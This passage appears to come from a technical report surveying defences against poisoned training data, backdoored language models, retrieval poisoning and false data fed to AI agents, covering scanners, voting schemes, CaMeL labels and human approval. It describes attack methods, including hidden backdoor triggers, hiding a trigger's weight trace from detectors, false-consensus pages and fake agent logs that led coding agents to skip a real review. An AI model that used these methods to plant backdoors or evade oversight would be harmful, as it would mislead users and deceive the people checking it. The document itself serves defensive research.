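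The proof requires the parts of the training data to be separate. The NSA recommends combining several distinct models so that poison affects only some of them, but models trained on the same poisoned crawl might all learn the same backdoor. The certificate also gives little protection on inputs where the vote is close, and none against an attacker who can add more examples than it covers.

A certificate describes the worst case, and a real attack would probably need more poisoned data. If each sub-model needed about 250 poisoned documents to learn a backdoor, changing 46 votes would take 46 × 250 = 11,500 documents. Developers cannot rely on an attack needing that many, because a different attack might change a vote with a single example.

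Training 250 sub-models may be practical for a small intrusion detector. But dividing the 260 billion training tokens of a 13-billion-parameter language model into 250 parts would leave each sub-model with enough text to train only about 52 million parameters. Training 250 full-size sub-models on separate data would take 250 times as much data and computing.

Each answer would also require running all 250 sub-models, and voting works best when answers can match exactly, which labels often do but paragraphs rarely do. A developer could save money by splitting only the fine-tuning data and starting every sub-model from the same pretrained model, but the certificate would then not cover poison in the pretraining data.

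### Searching a finished model

None of these defences helps someone who downloads an already poisoned model. Like the TrojAI teams, researchers in 2026 searched such models for the trigger or for traces of poisoning inside them.

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, built a scanner that looks for backdoor triggers in text the model has memorised. Poisoned models tend to memorise their poisoned examples, according to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026). The scanner prompts the model with the markers that normally structure a chat, collects the output, and cuts it into candidate triggers. It then tests each candidate. When a real trigger is present, the model focuses on it almost regardless of the rest of the prompt, and its output becomes much more predictable. The scanner does not need the exact string, because part of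 a trigger is often enough to set off the backdoor.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the scanner caught 36 of 41 poisoned models whose backdoors produced a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 21% (one-sided 95% confidence bound). The scanner also reconstructed a working trigger for most of the six models with a backdoor that produces insecure code. None of the models had more than 14 billion parameters.

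The scanner works best when the model has memorised a fixed trigger and gives a fixed response to it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a harder case, a backdoor triggered by obsessive enthusiasm about Harry Potter. Only 1 of 512 texts sampled from the model was related to the backdoor. The scanner also needs the model's parameters, so customers of a closed commercial model cannot run it.

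Ranking candidate triggers, as *ToxScreen* did, is simpler, but the results can easily mislead. The true trigger ranked first against about 24,000 random tokens in 14 of 28 tests. In one of those 14, though, 97% of the random tokens also set off the bad behaviour, so the top rank was uninformative. In a different test, the trigger ranked only 345th because so many other tokens worked better.

Searching for triggers of several tokens also means testing far more candidates, since 24,000 tokens form 576 million pairs and nearly 14 trillion sequences of three. The search therefore can't practically find longer triggers unless part of the trigger works by itself.

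Other scanners avoid this search by examining the model's parameters. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a rule that ranks possible trigger tokens without running the model. In two small models, GPT-2-medium and SmolLM2-360M, the rule ranked a real trigger token first for all 14 ordinary backdoors. Khilar also found that an attacker can defeat the rule by penalising, during training, the trace that the trigger leaves in the weights. This requires control of the training process, so someone who only posts poisoned text online could not do it directly.

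A backdoor scanner must also recognise clean models as clean. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) tested a scanner on five models with backdoors and 17 clean models. The scanner labelled four of the five "backdoored", but it labelled the fifth and all 17 clean models "suspicious". An organisation that rejected every suspicious model would therefore have rejected all the clean ones. Tanveer planted the backdoors by editing parameters, so the detection rate may not apply to backdoors planted by poisoning training data.

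Probes can detect a backdoor as it activates, even if nobody knows the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites probes that almost perfectly detected when a poisoned model was about to misbehave, scoring above 0.99 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. Some of these probes were trained on general contrasting examples that did not contain the trigger. The probes rely on an activating backdoor leaving a consistent sign inside the model. Researchers have mostly checked this on backdoors they planted themselves, and an attacker who controls training could try to hide the sign.

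### Removing a backdoor

Detecting a backdoor does not reveal how to remove it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters in which a trigger switches the output from English to French or German. Some internal features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not control the language. Switching off certain other features suppressed the backdoor.

Pruning, which deletes parts of a model, assumes that the backdoor occupies a small area while ordinary abilities are spread widely. ToxScreen found that whether this holds depends on the behaviour the backdoor triggers. For backdoors that stop a model from refusing harmful requests, removing half of the attention heads (components that relate words to each other) cut the average attack success rate (ASR) from about 21% to 10%, and the models kept about three-quarters of their exam score. For backdoors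 that make the model's tone negative, removing half of the heads or layers lowered the ASR from 46% to about 26%, with a similar loss of ability. With 90% removed, the ASR rose to between 61% and 81%, although exam scores had fallen to the level of guessing.

Further training on clean data does not reliably remove a backdoor unless that data happens to contradict the hidden behaviour. Microsoft notes that several kinds of safety training failed to remove backdoors in earlier experiments at Anthropic.

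Targeted latent adversarial training aims to remove unwanted behaviour without finding the trigger that activates it. The defender disturbs the model's internal activations until the behaviour appears, then trains the model to behave well despite the disturbance. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that this improved removal without knowledge of the trigger. The defender still has to know what kind of behaviour to look for.

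It is also hard to tell whether removal has worked. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Dubiński and colleagues in which later harmless fine-tuning hid a model's misalignment from general tests, but the misalignment remained on prompts that resembled the original training data. A developer who tests a repaired model only on ordinary prompts could therefore wrongly conclude that the problem is fixed.

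Retraining without the poisoned examples avoids that uncertainty, but the developer has to know which examples to leave out. If a source turns out to be malicious, the developer can use signed records of origin to find the examples that came from it. If the developer saved copies of the model during training, it can restart from the last copy made before the poisoned data was used instead of repeating the whole run.

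## Defences applied when the system decides

False readings and documents can still arrive after the training data has been cleaned, so operators have to deal with them while the system is in use. The simplest proposal is to accept only data that comes with proof of its origin.

### What a signature proves

The argument for this proposal is that a system can rely on authenticated data. The argument assumes that the source is who it claims to be, that nobody has altered the data, and that the source is right.

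Digital signatures support the first two premises. The sender's software computes a code from the data and a secret key, and anyone can check the code with the matching public key. If someone changes the data, the check fails. A sender can sign a false statement as easily as a true one, so a signature doesn't support the third premise.

Content Credentials is a prominent scheme for photographs, video and documents, developed by the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a non-profit standards body. A Content Credential is a signed record attached to a file. It lists facts about the file's history, such as which tool created it and whether someone cropped it or used AI. It also contains a code computed from the file, so any later change to the file invalidates the record.

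C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) describes two positive results from checking a file's credentials. "Valid" means that nobody has tampered with the file or its record. "Trusted" means that the signer is also on C2PA's list of trusted signers. Neither result means that the content is accurate. C2PA (2025) states that credentials show only whether the provenance information is well-formed, intact and from a known signer, not whether it is true. If a listed signer puts today's date on last year's photograph of a damaged substation, the check will still return "trusted".

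A missing credential is hard to interpret because taking a screenshot or re-exporting a file can strip the record, and only 54 products from 31 companies had passed C2PA's conformance tests by May 2026. C2PA advises caution with files that have no credential, but a system that rejected them all would probably discard most genuine files. Hidden watermarks can link a stripped file to its record, though attackers can sometimes remove or fake them.

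Genuine accounts can also post falsehoods. On 9 January 2024, the official X account of the US Securities and Exchange Commission falsely announced that the agency had approved funds that hold bitcoin. According to the SEC (2024), someone had taken control of the phone number linked to the account. Staff had asked X to switch off the account's second login check six months earlier, after having trouble logging in, and it was still off. A program that verified the post would have found that it came from the right account and that its text was unaltered.

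The SEC did not write the post, so the first premise was false of the agency. But a machine can check only the account or the key, and someone else can take control of either. The Journal's *An Garda's social media accounts are promoting cryptocurrencies after an apparent hack* describes a similar case, in which two Irish police accounts filled with hundreds of posts advertising a cryptocurrency wallet. In other cases the owner lies, and even if ships had to sign their AIS messages, the tanker *Hyperion* could have signed its false track.

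Authentication still helps. In the earlier example, where an attacker might be using a medical journal's name, proof that the journal published the claim would raise the probability that the claim is true from 27% to 50%. It could not raise it further, because the remaining doubt is about how often the journal is right.

### Answering from each document separately

A system that cannot tell which source is right can still limit how much any one source affects the answer. Normally, a model reads all the retrieved passages together, so one passage can discredit the others, for instance by calling them outdated. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu et al., 2024) proposes a method called RobustRAG, which has the model answer from each passage separately and then combines the answers.

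Suppose a user asks which mountain is the highest, and the search returns five passages, one of them malicious. The model answers the question five times, seeing a different passage each time. Three answers are "Everest", one is "I don't know", and the malicious passage produces "Fuji". However persuasive that passage is, it can affect only one answer, and Everest wins by three votes to one.

Free text makes counting harder, because "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" are the same answer in different words. One version of RobustRAG therefore extracts keywords from each answer and counts each keyword at most once per answer, so a malicious passage that repeats "Fuji" a hundred times adds only one to the count. It then asks the model to answer using only the keywords that came up often enough. Another version combines the answers word by word, adding up the probabilities that the model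 assigns to each possible next word when it reads each passage separately. Because no probability can exceed 1, one passage can add at most 1 to any word's total.

These limits make it possible to certify an answer, meaning to prove that the attacker cannot change it. Suppose a system retrieves ten passages to answer a multiple-choice question, and an attacker's two passages displace the two lowest-ranked genuine ones. If the remaining eight give five votes for Everest, two for K2 and one "I don't know", the attacker can raise K2 to at most four, so the answer will be Everest whatever the two malicious passages contain. A third malicious passage could force a tie.

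Xiang and colleagues mainly considered one malicious passage among ten. On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about recent news, RobustRAG answered 71% of questions correctly without an attack, compared with 69% for an ordinary system. It could certify a correct answer for 38% of the questions. It cut the success rate of two known attacks from over 90% to about 10%, which was better than its guarantee. The tests used Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5, so the figures are mainly of historical interest, but the voting argument does not depend on the model.

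Isolation works less well when the answer depends on combining documents. Establishing what an intruder did, for example, often requires reading two log records together, so a model that saw one record at a time would miss it. Putting several passages in each group helps, but it leaves fewer groups in the vote. If all the passages are in one group, nothing is isolated, and a single bad passage can control the answer.

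### Newer versions of the vote

RobustRAG also has to run the model many times for each question. *PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by comparing embeddings instead of answers. It forms every possible combination of a few retrieved texts and looks for the tightest cluster containing more than half of the combinations. It then gives the model a weighted average of the texts at the centre of that cluster. With 20% of the retrieved texts poisoned, it reached 71% accuracy on one set of questions, with an attack success rate (ASR) of 1%.

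The method works only if more than half of the combinations are free of poison, which is stricter than requiring a majority of clean texts. Ten texts form 45 pairs, of which 28 are clean if two texts are poisoned but only 21 if three are, so the method tolerates at most two poisoned texts when it uses pairs. With combinations of three texts, two poisoned texts are too many, because only 56 of the 120 combinations would be clean.

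PRA-RAG's guarantee is also weaker than RobustRAG's, because it only limits how far poison can move the averaged embedding, and a small move might still change the answer. Tan and colleagues say that the method works even when clean and poisoned texts have very similar embeddings, but their argument that the chosen texts are clean assumes that the two kinds are separable. That assumption might not hold if an attacker writes poison that closely resembles genuine text.

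Recent attacks have had some success against the original design. *Logic Hijacking of RAG* (2026) tested a single poisoned document against a defence built like RobustRAG, using 100 target questions from each of three datasets. The attack succeeded on 43%, 39% and 20% of them. The single-passage attack by Zhang and colleagues, which presents the right answer as outdated, succeeded on 48%, 34% and 29%. These results are consistent with the certificate, which never covered every question. If only one genuine passage contains the answer and the others produce "I don't know", one malicious passage is enough for a tie.

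### How a minority can win the vote

Xiang and colleagues state that these defences require useful genuine passages to outnumber malicious ones. This is stricter than the condition people often give, that attackers control only a minority of the retrieved documents. If three of ten passages are malicious and only two of the other seven address the question, the malicious passages win the vote despite being a minority. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) relates such voting rules to older methods for combining unreliable inputs, some of which tolerate corruption of up to half the inputs. The same limit applied to sensors that all measure one quantity.

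Attackers need even fewer documents when honest sources disagree, as they often do about products. Suppose a search for the best password manager returns ten pages:

| Recommended product | Pages |
|---|---|
| Product A | 2 |
| Product B | 2 |
| Product C | 2 |
| Product D | 1 |
| The attacker's product | 3 |

The attacker has 30% of the pages and the most votes. A rule that kept only answers with at least three votes would leave the attacker's product as the only option. False consensus creates this situation, and Chen and colleagues' version of the attack used exactly three pages. Isolation treats separate documents as independent sources. It stops one page from influencing how the model reads another, but it cannot reveal that one person wrote both.

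In *Rescuing the Unpoisoned*, Kim, Lee and Koo (2025) tested defences when malicious passages outnumbered genuine ones four to one. Attacks on a system that used Google's Gemini succeeded 89% of the time with no defence, 69% with RobustRAG and 2% with RAGDefender, their own method. RAGDefender groups passages by their wording and removes those most similar to each other, on the assumption that malicious passages written for one question tend to look alike.

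RAGDefender treats close agreement between passages as a warning, much as researchers do with ships that jump to the same point. This works against an attacker who produces near-copies, but not necessarily against one who writes a review, a forum post and a news article in different styles. It can also penalise honest agreement, because ten newspapers that print the same agency report would look like a group of poisoned passages. The version for simple questions always divides the retrieved passages into two groups and removes as many passages as one group contains, so it discards some even when nobody has attacked.

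With either kind of counting, the operator still needs to know who is behind each page. If the operator can establish that three sites have one owner, the system can count them as one vote, and the attacker in the password-manager example drops from first place to joint last.

### Labels that follow each value

Voting can protect a system's answers, but a single false value can be enough to misdirect an agent's action. Data-flow tracking restricts what the agent can do with false data, even if the model accepts it as true. Researchers at Google DeepMind introduced the best-known example, CaMeL, in 2025. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains how CaMeL works and extends it.

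CaMeL uses two language models. The planner sees the user's request but no outside data, and it writes a short program to carry out the request. The quarantined model reads outside data, such as emails, but cannot use tools and can only return values, such as a name or an address. The interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the planner's program.

Suppose the user asks the agent to find Bob's email address in a chat channel and tell him that the meeting is at three. The plan has three steps: read the channel, have the quarantined model extract the address, and send the message. An attacker who posts in the channel cannot add a step, because the planner wrote the plan without reading the channel. But the attacker can post a false address for Bob, and the quarantined model may return it.

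Labels deal with this second problem. The interpreter labels every value with where it came from and who may read it, and anything computed from the value inherits the label. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy. Here the address is labelled as coming from the chat channel, which any member can write to. If the policy allows messages only to addresses from a trusted source, the interpreter blocks this one.

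The check does not depend on recognising an attack, so rewording the attack does not get around it. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) contrasts this check with a sandbox, which limits the tools an agent can use. If the sandbox allows email, an attacker can still get the agent to send secrets in a plausible message. CaMeL can allow an email to a colleague but block it if its contents or recipient came from a disallowed source.

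Provenance labels are reliable only if the software assigns them correctly. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study in which one planted line of text defeated a simple provenance check in most of the runs that the check would otherwise have flagged. The check trusted text inside a tool's output that described where the output came from. The fix was to have the agent's software match each result to a tool call it had made. Labels must also stay attached when content is summarised or moved into memory, so that later checks can use them.

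### Seven defences against false data

Choi and colleagues compared data-flow tracking with six other kinds of defence in the agent built on GPT-5.2. They ran 935 standard instruction injections and 108 attacks that disguised an attacker's text as trusted data, such as a sender's name. They tested CaMeL without policies, with normal tracking and with strict tracking.

| Defence | What it does | Success rate of data injection |
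|---|---|---|
| None added | Relies on the model's own training | 49.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | Scans incoming text for injected commands | 50.0% |
| AlignmentCheck | Asks a second model whether each action fits the user's request | 45.4% |
| IsolateGPT | Plans first, then carries out the plan with separate agents | 40.7% |
| Random field names | Makes the format of trusted data hard to imitate | 28.7% |
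| CaMeL without policies | Separates the planner from the model that reads outside data | 25.0% |
| CaMeL, normal tracking | Adds labels and policies | 23.1% |
| Progent | Limits actions with rules outside the model | 22.2% |
| CaMeL, strict tracking | Also labels whatever depends on a choice made using untrusted data | 0% |

The instruction injections succeeded at most 0.7% of the time, with or without an added defence. A test limited to those attacks would have made all the defences look excellent without showing which ones helped.

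The two model-based checks failed for different reasons. Prompt Guard 2 flagged none of the 108 data injections, because they contained no commands to detect. AlignmentCheck compares the agent's actions with the user's request, but in these attacks the agent still does what the user asked, using false data.

Separating the planner from the data halved the success rate. The remaining attacks made the quarantined model extract the wrong value, as with Bob's address. Normal tracking should have caught many of these, but Choi and colleagues found that a software bug caused values to lose their labels when the quarantined model extracted them. The 23.1% reflects this bug as well as the design, and a corrected version might do much better.

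Strict tracking also covers indirect influence. Suppose a plan pays an invoice only if the latest email is from Alice. The amount and account number may come from the user's own records, but an attacker who forges the sender can still trigger the payment. Strict tracking marks the payment as dependent on untrusted data, so a policy can block it.

No successes in 108 attempts is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2.7%, by the same calculation as for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Confidence is better founded here because the interpreter enforces the policy even if the model is misled, though only for actions the policies cover. Choi and colleagues had to extend CaMeL's policies to cover the agent's final answers, and they say that writing complete policies for real settings is much harder.

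### The cost of strict tracking

The agent completed 83 of 96 ordinary tasks (86.5%) with no added defence and 35 (36.5%) with strict tracking. Progent and random field names kept utility above 80% but let through more than a fifth of the attacks. No defence in the test combined high utility with a very low attack success rate.

Much of the loss comes from labels that spread too far. If an agent summarises ten emails and one is from a stranger, the cautious choice is to label the whole summary untrusted, and everything computed from it inherits the label. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls this label explosion, in which every value eventually carries every label and the labels no longer distinguish anything.

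Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL on 97 AgentDojo tasks with no attack present, using Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. CaMeL completed 49 tasks. Both CaMeL and the new system blocked the plan on 17 tasks. Another 22 failed under both systems because the plan did not do what the user wanted, so the labels did not cause all the failures. A better planner would probably fix many of those 22.

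Other designs reduce task completion less. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) lets a model use tools even after it has read untrusted data, but restricts which tools it can use according to what it has read. On AgentDojo's workplace-chat tasks, this design completed about twice as many tasks as CaMeL when both enforced their policies. With policies switched off, the advantage shrank to about 15%, which suggests that most of the difference comes from how the policies are enforced. The test provides little evidence about security, because all the models resisted all 105 attacks even without policies.

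*Sightline* (2026) instead estimates which inputs influenced an output and drops the labels of the rest. In its AgentDojo test, it removed more surplus labels than any of the seven alternatives and let no attack through. But the estimate can be wrong, and CaMeL's protection depends on never dropping a label that matters. An attacker who knew about the estimator could also try to hide an input's influence from it.

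A simpler improvement is to keep trusted and untrusted material separate from the start. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* suggests summarising the two separately, so that one email from a stranger does not taint the summary of nine from colleagues. In multi-agent systems, *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) reports that the pattern of connections between agents strongly predicts how much enforcement reduces utility. Operators control that pattern, so they can reduce the loss without changing the model.

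Tracking is least useful when the purpose of the task is to use outside data. A search agent has to base its answers on pages that strangers wrote, and a policy that forbade this would leave it with nothing to report. A security analyst has the same problem with logs, which also limits how much of outsiders' text can be removed from telemetry. Signatures can help slightly. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests that signed documentation, or a code change from an authenticated maintainer, might justify a looser policy. That moves the risk to the maintainer's key and judgement, as the SEC's case showed.

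Labels also record only where data came from, so if someone tampers with a trusted sensor, its false voltage readings will pass every policy.

### Why approval can fail

When a policy doesn't produce a decision, the usual fallback is to ask a person. Nikolaou and colleagues include this fallback in their example of a security agent that can disconnect a computer from the network. Their system checks the whole plan before any step runs, using rules such as "confirm the computer before isolating it" and "get approval before strong action". If a plan breaks a rule, the system returns the rule and how the plan broke it, so the planner can add the missing step.

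The researchers wrote seven unsafe plans, each breaking one rule. Their system caught all seven, while a simplified CaMeL caught only the plan to block an internet address taken from untrusted text. The comparison was one-sided because the researchers deliberately chose rules that CaMeL cannot easily express. In a more interesting test, a user claimed that time was short and told the agent to skip approval. The system rejected the resulting plan, so a rushed or deceived user could not get the agent to break the rule.

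The approval rule requires the agent to request approval before it acts. Whether approval helps often depends on what the approver sees, which the rule does not specify. Choi and colleagues found that Claude in Chrome asked before clicking but did not tell the user which element it would click or why. Users therefore could not tell a harmful click from a harmless one.

More information does not help if it comes from the same false record. In another of their attacks, someone proposes a malicious change to a software project and includes a fake excerpt of the agent's activity log in the description. The excerpt shows the agent fetching the code and finding it harmless. Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI all took this for a real step, skipped the actual code and moved to accept the change. They asked the user first, but the explanation they showed described a review that had never happened.

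AlignmentCheck shows that an automated reviewer can also mislead a human reviewer. It referred 14 of the 108 attacks to a person, but for 13 of those it gave a reason unrelated to the injected data. Someone who checked that reason and found it baseless might well have approved the action.

A second reviewer helps most when it is likely to make different mistakes from the first. Suppose false records fool an agent 20% of the time and would also fool a person who examined the evidence separately 20% of the time. If those errors are independent, only 4% of attacks will fool both. If the person reads only the agent's account, whatever fooled the agent has already shaped what the person sees, and the share of attacks that fool both could stay close to 20%.

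### What independent checking adds

A developer could open the proposal containing the malicious code change on GitHub and read the code. Choi and colleagues note that this could catch the attack but defeats the purpose of having an agent do the review. That is a fair objection to checking everything by hand, but it is weaker for the few actions that are hard to undo, such as installing software or sending money.

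Software can do some of the checking that would otherwise fall to the person approving the agent's actions. The agent's program has a record of which tools the agent has called, so it can reject a code change if the agent never fetched the code. It can also build the approval screen from the original record instead of the model's explanation. A GitHub comment that imitates a maintainer would then appear under the name of the account that posted it. These steps don't rely on a model to recognise the deception, and they leave the person with fewer requests to investigate.

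The right check depends on which premise is in doubt. Checking the original record shows whether the agent misread it or someone altered a copy. This check would not have exposed the false SEC announcement, because the post was on the agency's genuine account. Catching it required another channel, such as the agency's website or a call to its press office on a known number. Similarly, rereading a suspect voltage from the same sensor will only repeat the error, while a nearby meter or a technician on site might reveal it.
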